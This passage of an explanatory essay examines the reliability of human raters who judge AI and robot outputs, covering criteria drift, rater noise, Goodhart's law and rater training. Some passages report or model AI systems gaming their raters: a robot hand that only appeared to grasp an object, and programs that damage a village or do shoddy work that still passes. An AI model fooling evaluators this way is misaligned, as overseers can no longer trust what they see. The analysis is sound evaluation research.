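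In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) described a similar process, which they called "criteria drift", among people who grade the output of AI language models. They studied nine professionals using a tool they had built to help people turn their criteria into automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria, some of which seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen. A study of nine people can't show how common this is, but it raises a problem for anyone who asks for a complete list of criteria before the grading starts. People are unlikely to think of writing a rule about waterfalls hanging from floating blocks, for example, if they have never seen a program make one.

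### Praising a robot that is learning

People who train a robot often judge its behaviour against what it usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017), online workers trained a simulated dog. They gave the same behaviour more favourable feedback if the dog had been performing badly than if it had been performing well.

The researchers then designed a learning method for feedback of this kind. It treats praise as an estimate of

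*A* = *Q* − *V*,

where *Q* is the value of what the robot has just done and *V* is the value of its usual behaviour in that situation. Suppose a robot normally leaves the living room at 4 out of 10 for tidiness. One day it reaches 6, and its owner is delighted (*A* = +2). Some months later its usual standard is 7, and a room at 6 now disappoints the same owner (*A* = −1).

This is a sensible way to teach, since it rewards improvement and discourages slipping back, but it is a bad way to measure success. A robot whose room scored 9 every day would earn an *A* of zero, while a usually poor robot would earn a lot of praise on a good day. The monthly total of praise could even fall while the rooms get tidier. The instructions should make clear whether raters are judging the room or encouraging the robot.

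### Showing the same 40 rooms again

An organiser can detect drift by including the same reference results in early and late batches without telling the raters which ones they are. Suppose a rater passes 24 of 40 recorded rooms in the first week and 30 of the same 40 in the third. The recordings are the same, so the difference must come from the rater. The rater's standard may have moved, but ordinary inconsistency can also change the total.

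To tell the difference, the organiser should count how many verdicts changed in each direction.

| | Only towards leniency | In both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from fail to pass | 6 | 12 |
| Changed from pass to fail | 0 | 6 |
| Net change in passes | +6 | +6 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction are equally likely | 3% | 24% |

If only six verdicts changed, all towards leniency, that is fairly good evidence of drift. If 18 changed, 12 one way and six the other, the rater is so inconsistent that it's hard to tell whether there is also drift.

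If the pass rate for the robot's new rooms rose from 60% to 75%, as it did for the reference rooms, the ratings are no evidence that the robot improved. If it rose to 85%, the robot probably did improve, but subtracting the 15-point drift gives only a rough estimate of how much. This is because drift mostly changes verdicts on borderline rooms, and the new rooms may include more or fewer of those than the reference set.

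For the same reason, a reference set should contain plenty of borderline rooms. Ratings of spotless rooms would hardly change if a rater's standard moved. Suppose the number of stray objects a rater will accept averages five and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two. If that average rises to six, the chance of passing a room with one stray object rises from 98% to 99%, but the chance of passing a room with five rises from 50% to 69%.

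Choosing reference rooms because of their first-week verdicts can make a rater's standard seem to drift when it hasn't. If the organiser picks 20 rooms because they failed in the first week, but the rater would pass each of them half the time on any given day, about ten will pass when shown again. Choosing the rooms before anyone judges them avoids this. Raters may also recognise a memorable room and repeat their old verdict, which would hide drift.

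Reference results can show that a standard has moved even without a correct score, but a correct score helps in deciding whether the standard moved in a good direction. The research that Measurement Incorporated describes used benchmark answers that experts had already scored, so the researchers could compare raters with the experts as well as with earlier raters.

### When everyone moves together

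Raters can agree with each other even when their standards have shifted together. Suppose two raters pass the same 24 reference rooms in the first week and the same 30 in the third. Both have changed their minds about six rooms, but Cohen's kappa is 1 in both weeks because it only compares the raters with each other within each week.

Raters' standards may shift in the same direction because they have all seen the robot's work improve, or because they discuss difficult cases and settle on a new rule. Comparing each rater's severity with the group's average won't reveal this, since the average shifts too. To detect it, the organiser has to compare verdicts on the same results made at different times.

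Pairwise comparison cancels out changes in how strict a rater is, just as it cancels out differences in strictness between raters, as long as the rater applies the same standard to both results. It should also matter less if a rater starts to count more rooms as "untidy", because the rater can compare two rooms without deciding whether either is untidy. That shift matters again if the form also asks whether each room passes. A rater's willingness to call a draw could also change over time.

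Comparing two videos doesn't help when raters change what they value. A rater who comes to care more about style during the competition may switch from preferring a plain, harmless house to preferring a handsome one whose builder tore up a farm. If the rater watches one video after the other, serial dependence could also affect the comparison by making the second waterfall seem more like the first than it is.

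Comparisons rank results only within the group that raters compared. To find out whether a robot improved between January and June, an organiser could therefore ask raters to compare January rooms with June rooms in the same sitting, without telling them which are which.

### When a standard ought to change

Drift in a rater's standard is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who starts to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, and contrast this with a police officer who starts to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. It may not matter if "beautiful" depends on the other entries when a prize goes to the best waterfall of the year, but the standard has to stay the same to support a claim that programs have improved over three years.

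Raters' standards sometimes also change because they come to understand the task better. Suppose a rater begins by failing every Minecraft house with a flat roof, then notices after twenty videos that several of the village's own houses have flat roofs. The rater starts to pass such houses, which is what the person who set the task wanted. In the reference results, this change would appear as growing leniency, just as it would if the rater had become tired and careless. If the organiser insisted on the original standard, flat-roofed houses would keep failing wrongly.

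People seem to revise their views readily when they can. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) let people examine several possible versions of a program while teaching it a category, and found that people naturally made revision part of the process.

Researchers can help distinguish learning from unwanted drift by showing raters their early and late verdicts on the same house and asking why they differ. A rater who has noticed the village's flat roofs can explain the change and will want to correct the earlier verdicts. The students who called purple dots blue probably couldn't have given such a reason, since the shift occurred even among those offered money to be consistent. People can invent reasons afterwards, so an explanation isn't proof, but a specific one is easy to check against the village.

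If the new standard is better, raters need to rejudge the early houses by it so that houses from the first and third weeks are held to the same standard. Rejudging 200 houses at five minutes each would take about 17 hours.

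## How does rater noise let a result pass that misses the intention?

Even a rater whose standard never changes will sometimes pass a bad result or fail a good one. These mistakes do the most damage when many of the results satisfy only a proxy for the intention.

Suppose a robot tidies 100 living rooms. In 20 of them it puts everything away, as the owners intended. In the other 80 it just clears the floor by pushing things under the furniture. A rater who looks in from the door passes 90% of the properly tidied rooms (18) and 20% of the others (16). The rater judges 82 of the 100 rooms correctly, but only 18 of the 34 rooms that pass (53%) were tidied as the owners intended.

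The less often the robot succeeds, the smaller the share of passes that are genuine. With the same rater, 82% of passes would be genuine if half of the rooms were properly tidied, but only 19% if one room in 20 was.

### Different mistakes and shared mistakes

Now suppose three raters judge each room and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, one rater's mistake about a room doesn't make the others more likely to make it too. The majority then passes a good room with probability

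0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.97,

and a bad room with probability

0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.10.

About 70% of the passes are now genuine. If all three raters make exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 53%.

Raters on a real panel probably share some errors and make others independently. Suppose all of them pass ten of the 80 bad rooms because they can't see under the furniture from the door. If each rater also independently passes about 9% of the other 70, each still passes about 16 bad rooms in total.

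| Who decides | Good rooms passed, of 20 | Bad rooms passed, of 80 | Genuine share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| Three raters, independent mistakes | 19.4 | 8.3 | 70% |
| Three raters, ten rooms that fool everyone | 19.4 | 11.5 | 63% |
| Three raters, identical mistakes | 18 | 16 | 53% |

If raters make mistakes independently, a large enough panel will get almost every room right. But if every rater mistakenly passes the same ten rooms, those rooms will pass however large the panel is, and the share of passing rooms that meet the intention can't rise above 20 / 30, or 67%.

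Cohen's kappa between two raters is about 0.35 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if their mistakes are identical. A panel whose raters all make the same mistakes therefore looks more reliable, even though extra raters can't improve it.

A bad result is also more likely to pass if new raters can judge it after a rejection. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of passing a bad room, and the robot's owner shows the room to a new rater after each rejection, the room has a 67% chance of passing within five ratings.

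### Choosing the best of 16

People often use ratings to choose a winner instead of passing or failing each result. A simple model of a rater's score is

score = intended quality + proxy bonus + random noise.

The proxy bonus is the extra score raters give for a feature that isn't part of the intention, such as the height of a waterfall. Random noise changes from one rating to the next.

Suppose first that there is no proxy bonus, and that one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.30, as in the invented waterfall scores earlier. Score and quality then correlate at √0.30, or 0.55. If everything follows a bell curve, the best of 16 waterfalls is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one, and a perfect rater would always find it. Choosing the waterfall with the highest noisy score gains only

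0.55 × 1.77 ≈ 0.97

standard deviations of quality. To gain 1.77 with such noisy scores, the organiser would have to choose from about 1,000 waterfalls.

The winner's score also overstates its quality. On average, the score is 3.22 standard deviations of quality above the mean, more than three times the winner's real lead of 0.97. The highest-scoring of 16 waterfalls is probably a good one that also got a lucky rating.

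This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns tend to break down when people rely on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In the simplest, which they call regressional, selecting for a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They model the measure as the goal plus bell-curve noise, as in the waterfall example, and say that this happens with any inexact measure.

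*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for it by multiplying each waterfall's lead over the mean by the reliability of its rating. This gives a realistic estimate of the winner's quality, and it can also change the winner if some waterfalls have more ratings than others. Suppose one rater puts waterfall A 2 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and the average of five raters puts waterfall B 1.5 above it. A single rating has a reliability of 0.30 and the five-rater average has 0.68, so A's expected lead is 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 and B's is 1.5 × 0.68 = 1.02. But if every waterfall has one rating, the correction doesn't change the order, so it recovers none of the lost quality.

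### Selecting for the proxy

Suppose next that half of what raters agree on is extra points for height, which has nothing to do with quality. Two raters' scores still correlate at 0.30, so the correlation doesn't reveal the change. The table shows the average gain in quality, in standard deviations, from choosing the one with the highest average score out of 16.

| Raters per waterfall | Gain with no bonus | Gain if half of the agreement is a bonus |
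|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| 30 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| No noise left | 1.77 | 1.25 |

In the last column, height increases exactly as much as quality. Adding raters removes the noise that hid both, so the organiser gets better waterfalls that are also needlessly tall, and never reaches 1.77.

The effect is worse if builders earn the bonus at the expense of quality. If the bonus varies twice as much as quality and the two correlate at −0.5, the highest-scoring waterfall is on average no better than one picked at random. If the bonus varies three times as much, the highest-scoring waterfall is on average worse than a random pick.

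Manheim and Garrabrant's other three variants help explain where such bonuses come from. In the extremal variant, selection reaches results so unusual that the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Taller waterfalls may look better up to a point, but a program that builds the tallest one possible may put its top out of view. In the causal variant, somebody raises the score on the measure without bringing the goal any closer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, somebody with different goals exploits the measure. For example, a cleaner who knows that the owner checks only the floor might neglect everything else.

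### A few very large errors

These calculations all assume bell-curve noise, in which very large errors are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that other kinds of noise can have much worse effects. They ask whether higher scores still go with higher quality among the top-scoring results, mostly assuming that the error is unrelated to quality.

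If raters' errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and quality shrinks very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If errors follow an exponential curve, which makes large errors more common, and quality has an upper limit, quality stops improving beyond a certain score. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, enormous errors are more common than enormous differences in quality. The correlation then becomes negative among the top scores, so stricter selection makes the chosen results worse. With such thick-tailed errors, choosing anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive even if score and quality correlate at 0.9 overall.

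A 0-to-10 form limits how large errors can be, so they can't follow a true power law, but rare slips can have a similar effect. Suppose waterfalls average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and raters score them perfectly except that one rating in 100 is an accidental 10. The reliability of these scores is 0.79, which most researchers would consider good. The table compares them with scores of the same reliability that contain ordinary bell-curve noise.

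| Waterfalls to choose from | Gain with bell-curve noise | Gain with rare slips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.23 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 2.70 | 0.02 |

With 500 waterfalls, at least one is almost certain to receive an accidental 10, so the "best" waterfall is effectively chosen at random. The reliability coefficient doesn't show this, because it is the same in both columns. Anyone who picks a single winner from hundreds of results should therefore look at the winner again.

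### When honest and proxy-seeking builders look alike

Rater noise can also make a result that satisfies only the proxy hard to tell from one that meets the intention. Suppose one program builds a house without harming the village, and another builds an equally attractive house with blocks taken from a villager's wall. A rater notices the damage in only 20% of comparisons and otherwise picks a winner by tossing a coin. The first program then wins 60% of the time: the 20% of comparisons where the rater notices the damage, plus half of the remaining 80%. Confirming that preference takes nearly 200 comparisons. With only five, the program that damaged the village will win the majority about 32% of the time.

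Raters who don't notice the damage might call a draw instead of guessing. The honest program would then never lose, but about one in three sets of five comparisons would be all draws. Each draw would also count in TrueSkill as evidence that the two programs are about equally good.

If proper and shoddy work look the same, the quicker kind has an advantage. For example, a builder might receive a fixed payment for each house that passes and no penalty for those that fail. A properly built house takes ten minutes and passes 90% of the time, while a shoddy one takes two minutes and passes 20% of the time.

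| Who decides | Honest passes per hour | Shoddy passes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Three raters, independent mistakes | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Three raters, identical mistakes | 5.4 | 6.0 |

With one rater, the builder earns more from shoddy houses, even though each will probably fail. With three raters, the builder earns more from sound houses, but only if the raters' mistakes are independent. A program that learns from raters' verdicts could have the same incentive to do shoddy work if its time is fixed and quick attempts carry no penalty.

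### Waterfalls in the wrong place

Programs in real competitions can also satisfy a proxy but miss the intention. GoUp, the winner of the 2022 BASALT competition, was the program mentioned earlier that made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but in poor locations and with poor pictures. According to Milani and colleagues, it also did poorly on the other questions about the waterfall task, such as how efficiently it moved.

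GoUp's design may explain the gap. Its team noticed that all four tasks followed the same sequence, in which the player walks around, finds a target and carries out the task. They wrote some of the steps as ordinary code and trained the program to do the rest. Code that pours water in a suitable place doesn't have to account for what makes a good view.

The raters scored GoUp below the human experts on the waterfall task. It got 1.21 overall, compared with the experts' 1.94 and 2.42, though this was well above the next best program's 0.43. The case therefore shows that a crude criterion can miss most of what matters, but it doesn't show that noisy ratings let a bad waterfall pass.

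*BEDD* used a simpler proxy for success in its recordings of human players, which passed some failures and failed some successes. Milani and colleagues counted a recording as successful if the player ended it manually, instead of dying or running out of time. By this measure, 95% of the recordings were successful. One search for a cave ended in under two seconds, probably because of a misclick, and counted as a success. Some players built a waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out, which counted as a failure. Discarding very short recordings wouldn't have solved the problem, because another player really did find a cave in under three seconds. Such oddities made up less than 1% of recordings.

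In an early example of a result that fooled people, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand in 2017 using people's choices between short videos. The hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

Making ratings less noisy doesn't help if raters can't see the quality that matters. The BASALT organisers wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, but raters saw only videos of the results, not the methods. Milani and colleagues describe one team, KAIROS, that followed this aim closely but scored poorly, finishing ninth on the published leaderboard. The organisers had set aside separate research prizes for such work, and KAIROS won one.

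### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

The clearest evidence that raters can agree without detecting success comes from customer service. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 conversations in which a program dealt with a simulated retail or airline customer. The raters were paid, had no connection with the project and didn't know whether the program had completed the task. The researchers determined completion separately, mainly by checking whether the company's database showed the right changes.

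The raters agreed well about how satisfying the conversations were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, and one person's ratings typically correlated at 0.85 with another's. But satisfaction was not clearly associated with success (correlation −0.147, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.30 to 0.01).

| | Task completed | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rated satisfying (5 or more out of 7) | 17 | 23 |
| Rated lower | 47 | 63 |
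| Share rated satisfying | 27% | 27% |

Of the 40 conversations that satisfied raters, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample. Rater satisfaction therefore did not help predict whether the customer had received what they asked for.

Random noise can't explain this result. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three such raters a reliability of about 0.92, and correcting for the remaining noise would only change the correlation from −0.147 to −0.153. Additional raters like these would presumably have been just as satisfied with the failures.

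The raters also scored the conversations for respect, clarity and helpfulness, and for whether they would use the service again, but none of these scores had a correlation with success stronger than 0.17 in either direction. The scores correlated strongly with each other, and Bodhwani and colleagues think they mostly reflected a single feeling that the conversation had gone well.

One version of the program shows how that feeling can mislead people. The researchers had limited it to six steps, so it stopped early and completed none of its tasks. People still rated its conversations 4.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.15 for a version with normal settings that completed 67% of its tasks. If the 150 conversations were spread evenly over the 12 versions, each average comes from about a dozen conversations, which is too few to show that people preferred the interrupted version. But each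 of its replies read as helpful, and people evidently didn't mark it down much for leaving the tasks unfinished.

The raters were asked about satisfaction and may have reported it accurately, but it would be a mistake to use their answers as a measure of success. The sample also included versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse, so the association could be different in ordinary use. Real customers might become less satisfied when the refund didn't arrive.

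### Counting steps

In GAUGE, people agreed with each other but missed what the database showed. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the reverse, in that people agreed about a quality that a count did not capture. The study looked at programs that book taxi rides for Chinese-speaking users, and asked raters which of two conversations had completed the same request more efficiently. A panel of automatic judges had already decided that both were successful, so the raters judged only efficiency.

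The researchers also calculated an efficiency score, which falls with each unnecessary message to the user and each unnecessary background step, such as looking up an address. They used other human choices to decide how much a message should lower the score compared with a step.

In 23 pairs, the conversations differed only in the number of background steps. Two raters agreed on 78.3% of these pairs (kappa = 0.658). The calculated score matched one rater on 52.2% and the other on 60.9%. Adding the score as a third rater lowered alpha from 0.663 to 0.410.

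The number of steps is only a proxy for wasted effort, because it includes useful steps as well as useless ones. One program made five searches based on wrong guesses before it used the destination the user had given. Another program might take as many extra steps to check the travel time to several pickup points, which could help it meet the user's requirements. A person who reads the conversations can tell which steps were useful.

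With only 23 pairs, the difference could partly be luck. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 93% for the agreement between the two people and about 39% to 80% for the score's better result.

The score did much better when the conversations differed in the number of messages to the user, matching a human choice in 48 of 53 pairs (90.6%). It matched all 41 choices where the difference was large, but only seven of the 12 where it was small.

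### What experiments have and haven't tested

Measurements in these studies support parts of the argument. BASALT shows that a program can meet a simple criterion and still do poorly on the qualities people wanted. GAUGE shows that raters can agree closely on a judgement that has no clear relation to success, and RideWay suggests that a count can miss a difference that people agree on.

None of these studies varied how noisy the raters were and then counted how many bad results passed. The effects of random noise on the share of genuine passes, the quality of the best of 16 and the earnings of a shoddy builder are all calculations. They follow from their assumptions, but the 90% and 20% pass rates are invented, and real raters might make fewer mistakes or more. A direct test would need an independent record of which results were truly good, as the database provided in GAUGE. Such a record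 is easier to make for a living room, where somebody can look under the furniture, than for a scenic waterfall.

### Does random noise average out?

If random noise averages out, perhaps only shared bias deserves attention. This is largely true of totals. With pass rates of 90% and 20%, the share of rooms that pass is

0.2 + 0.7 × (share of genuine successes).

An organiser who knows both rates and sees 34% of a large number of rooms pass can work out that about 20% were properly tidied. Comparing pass rates will also usually put two robots in the right order if raters make the same kinds of mistake about both.

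The robots' order can change if one robot's failures look more like successes. Suppose robot A tidies 30% of its rooms properly and robot B only 20%. Raters pass 90% of the properly tidied rooms for both robots, but they pass 35% of B's bad rooms and only 20% of A's. A's pass rate is then 41% and B's is 46%. In this case, the objection that shared bias is the main problem is right, and rating more rooms would not help.

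But the organiser who works out that 20 of the 100 rooms are good still can't tell which 18 of the 34 rooms that passed are good. The mistakes don't cancel out either, because 16 bad rooms pass and only two good ones fail. Random noise averages out for a particular room only if several people judge it, and many evaluations don't have the budget for that.

Using several judges reduces errors only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this with four automatic judges. They had compared two of these with the human raters and found that they gave similar satisfaction ratings. In 87 pairs of service programs with similar success rates, the best single judge preferred the worse program 27 times, or 31%. Averaging all four judges also gave 27 errors, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same pairs.

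Han and colleagues had a person check 75 verdicts from RideWay's panel of three automatic judges on whether the program had succeeded. The judges had agreed on 61 and split two to one on 14. If each judge made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 14 splits would imply an error rate of about 7%, and the chance that all three would be wrong together even once in 75 cases would be only about 2%. The person disagreed with four of the unanimous verdicts. Some of those disagreements may have been the person's own mistakes, but it seems likely that the same cases were difficult for all three judges.

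People differ from each other in ways these programs may not, so the figures can't show how often human raters share mistakes. But three people looking at the same photograph from the same doorway will share some.

The 2022 BASALT rankings combine dozens of answers about each player, so random noise has a reasonable chance of averaging out. Someone who pays a cleaner after one look at one room relies on a single verdict. In the opening example, nearly half of the rooms that passed on such a verdict had toys under the furniture.

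## What makes judgements more reliable, and what can be lost?

Collecting more than one verdict, training the raters, asking narrower questions and correcting the scores afterwards can all raise agreement. Some of these methods do so by getting raters to agree on something other than what the person who set the task wanted.

### More raters

The Spearman–Brown formula, which gave the reliability of average scenery scores earlier, also shows how many raters an average needs. If one rater's scores have a reliability of *r*, the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability of *R* is

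*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *R*)].

The table applies the formula to the invented waterfall scores, for which *r* is 0.30. The costs are based on the 2022 BASALT competition, which spent about $4.87 on each valid answer. Each answer compared two videos, so this figure is only a rough guide to the cost of scoring one.

| Raters per waterfall | Reliability of the average | Cost per waterfall |
|---|---|---|
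| 1 | 0.30 | $5 |
| 3 | 0.56 | $15 |
| 5 | 0.68 | $24 |
| 10 | 0.81 | $49 |
| 21 | 0.90 | $102 |
| 50 | 0.96 | $244 |

Going from one rater to five adds 0.38, while going from 21 to 50 adds about 0.06. Ten waterfalls from each of the 17 players in 2022 would have cost about $17,400 at $102 per waterfall, more than the organisers spent on all four tasks.

An organiser who only wants to rank programs can get a more reliable average for the same money by having each rater judge a different waterfall. Suppose the quality of one program's waterfalls has a variance of 0.30, each rating adds independent noise with a variance of 0.70, and the organiser can afford 20 ratings per program. If five raters judge each of four waterfalls, the program's average has an error variance of 0.30/4 + 0.70/20 = 0.11. If each of 20 waterfalls gets one rating, the error variance is 0.30/20 + 0.70/20 = 0.05. Repeated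 ratings of one waterfall make sense when it might win a prize, or when the aim is to measure how far raters agree.

The formula fits real panels reasonably well. In *Better Together*, raters scored intelligence reports against American standards for good analysis. Averaging the scores of two raters gave a reliability of 0.50, three raters 0.61, and 15 raters 0.90. Based on the figure for two raters, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for 15. This isn't a strong test, because the small groups came from the same pool of raters as the large one.

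The predictions become useless when *r* is close to zero. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 196 raters if *r* is estimated at 0.02 but 76 if it is estimated at 0.05, and few studies are precise enough to distinguish the two. *Temporal Consistency and Averaging Sensitivity of Released Smart-Insole Gait Summaries*, which uses the same formula for repeated measurements of how people walk, gives no required number of measurements for gait measures whose reliability might be zero.

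Adding raters also helps only if more raters of the right kind exist. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents rating how aggressive their child is. The child has no other parents, so there is no point in calculating how reliable a larger panel of them would be. Similarly, ten neighbours rating how tidy a living room is would produce a steadier average than the owner alone, but that average would reflect the neighbours' idea of tidiness rather than the owner's. Adding raters also cannot remove a mistake that they all make.

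### Training and examples

Training can give raters the same idea of what each score means. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch an 11-minute video or not. The video explained, with examples, the nine-point scale that the National Institutes of Health, a large American research funder, uses for proposals. The professors then scored four short descriptions, such as a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses. The reliability of one rater's scores was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Trained professors chose the correct score 74% of the time, and the others 35%.

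The video helped experienced reviewers, who had served on 19 panels on average, as much as it helped novices. This may be partly because reviewers keep old habits from university marking. A mark of 50% is a fail in many university courses, but the middle of this scale means a "good" proposal.

Sattler and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably a best case. The descriptions came word for word from the scale's definitions, so each had a right answer, and nobody had to judge actual research. In earlier studies of full proposals, reliability was only 0.2 to 0.4. With just four descriptions, the confidence intervals are also wide, at 0.71 to 0.99 with the video and 0.32 to 0.96 without it. A similar video could teach BASALT raters that a 5 means "suits the village apart from one obvious flaw", but they could still disagree about whether a flat roof is a flaw.

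In other studies, the effect of training ranged from large to none. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* compared pairs of inexperienced raters who used a checklist for bias in medical trials. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across the checklist after standardised training, and from 0.00 to 0.38 after minimal training. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the reliability of scores for trainee doctors' teaching rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after the raters were trained. In the main study that followed, differences between raters explained only 2.1% of the variation in scores, and hardly any of that came from some raters being harsher than others.

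The review *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes an experiment in which eight surgeons scored a video of someone tying a simple knot. Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for the untrained surgeons and 0.71 for the trained ones. All eight had a standard checklist and already agreed well, which left little for training to improve. The training also focused on common rating errors, which the review describes as less effective than other approaches.

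Training raters can take hours or months. In *Validation of the modified Fresno Test*, two raters spent six hours on instruction, practice and discussion to learn to score a test of how well physical therapists use research evidence. At the $15 an hour that BASALT planned to pay in 2022, this would cost $90 per rater, less than having 21 people judge one waterfall. In *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, raters prepared for 15 weeks to judge how faithfully therapists delivered a parenting programme. They then rated practice videos and had to reach an average ICC above 0.70 with a lead rater's scores. One trainee never reached that level and contributed no ratings.

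The final panel agreed partly because the researchers had excluded a trainee who disagreed. Excluding the trainee makes sense if they had misunderstood a manual. But if an organiser chose raters this way to judge what is "scenic", the lead rater's taste would become the standard, and raters with other tastes would fail the training.

Examples raise a similar problem. The 2022 BASALT raters could watch videos that showed good attempts at each task and explained why they were good. Milani and colleagues don't report how much the videos helped. An example can convey things that are hard to put into words, such as how far a house may differ from its neighbours and still suit the village. But if the example waterfall happens to be tall, raters may start rewarding height. Showing raters several good waterfalls that have little else in common would make that less likely.

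### A definition or a rulebook?

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of written instructions. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
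| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. People who had it seemed to rely on their own views, and the posts they disagreed about did not differ systematically from those that divided the first group. The detailed guidelines raised agreement greatly. Chance agreement was about 0.7 in every group, so how often people used each label doesn't explain the increase.

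If kappa is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of about 15 people's personal views would be as reliable as the label of one person trained to use the guidelines. But the average would estimate what people in general find hateful, while the trained person's label estimates what the guidelines classify as hateful.

Röttger and colleagues think either aim can be legitimate, as long as researchers choose one deliberately. A researcher who wants to know what people believe should encourage them to use their own judgement. A social media company that wants moderators to enforce one policy should write the policy out in full. In 2021 a whistleblower revealed that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages. One advantage of a written standard is that outsiders can read it and object to it. But someone has to decide what it includes, and Röttger and colleagues warn that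 this choice may disregard people with minority views.

The same trade-off applies to judging whether a room is tidy. If the guidelines say that books belong on shelves, raters will agree that a stack of books beside the bed is untidy. An owner who wants the stack there will be worse off, because at least three in ten raters agreed with her when they used their own judgement.

### Splitting "suits the village"

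"Suits the village" combines several questions, and the 2022 BASALT form asked some of them separately. Three can be made quite concrete.

| Part | Narrower question | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Block type | Do other houses in the village use these blocks? | Whether the builder combined them in a similar way |
| Location | Is the house beside the village path? | Whether it crowds its neighbours |
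| Harm | Did the player damage a house or farm, take penned animals or attack a villager? | Whether flattening a hillside counts |

Two people with a list of the village's blocks should rarely disagree about block type. But a windowless cube of the right blocks beside the path would do well on all three questions. The organisers asked about "style" separately from block type, so they evidently thought style depended on more than the blocks. Other tasks are easier to divide into specific questions. For the animal pen, raters answered six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pen had a gate and whether it held two animals of the same kind. For the house, they answered only one yes-or-no question, which was about harm.

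Reliable answers to the parts still have to be combined. Suppose that block type, location and harmlessness vary equally and independently, and that two raters' scores for each part correlate at 0.80. One rater gives block type 60% of the weight and the other parts 20% each. The other rater gives harmlessness 60%. Their overall scores then correlate at only

0.80 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.51.

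If the organiser tells both raters to use the first rater's weights, the correlation between their scores rises to 0.80. But suppose the person who set the task cared most about harm. The raters now agree much better because the second rater has stopped using the right weights, and the correlation between the second rater's scores and what that person wanted falls from 0.89 to 0.57.

Raters don't always agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, 15 raters scored dogs on 12 specific qualities and on overall performance. A single rater's overall score had a reliability of 0.325, and eight of the 12 specific scores were less reliable than that. The specific scores ranged from 0.12 for independence to 0.47 for motivation. Even "detect and locate", which sounds the most factual, reached only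 0.15. If most of the dogs found the explosives, there may have been few real differences to detect. The overall score may also be more reliable than many of the specific ones because a rater's mistakes about qualities such as speed and stamina partly cancel out.

### Correcting the raters afterwards

Statistical models can sometimes extract more information from ratings an organiser already has. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an influential one in 1979. It assumes that every room has one true label and that each rater has their own error rates, such as a 10% chance of calling an untidy room tidy and a 5% chance of the reverse. Since both the labels and the error rates are unknown, the method starts with estimated labels, for instance from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until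 the estimates settle.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose half of all rooms are tidy, one rater is right 95% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The good rater calls a room untidy and the other two call it tidy. The two possible explanations have relative weights of

- 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152 if the room is untidy
- 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018 if the room is tidy.

The room is therefore untidy with a probability of 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%.

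The method needs at least three raters, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong. In its basic form it also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, and that all untidy rooms are equally hard to recognise. If two raters look only from the door and a third looks under the bed, the two will keep making the same mistakes, and the method will probably score the third rater as the unreliable one. The method also assumes that there is one true label, which is doubtful for "scenic".

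The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, corrects for severity. For a pass-or-fail judgement it can be written as

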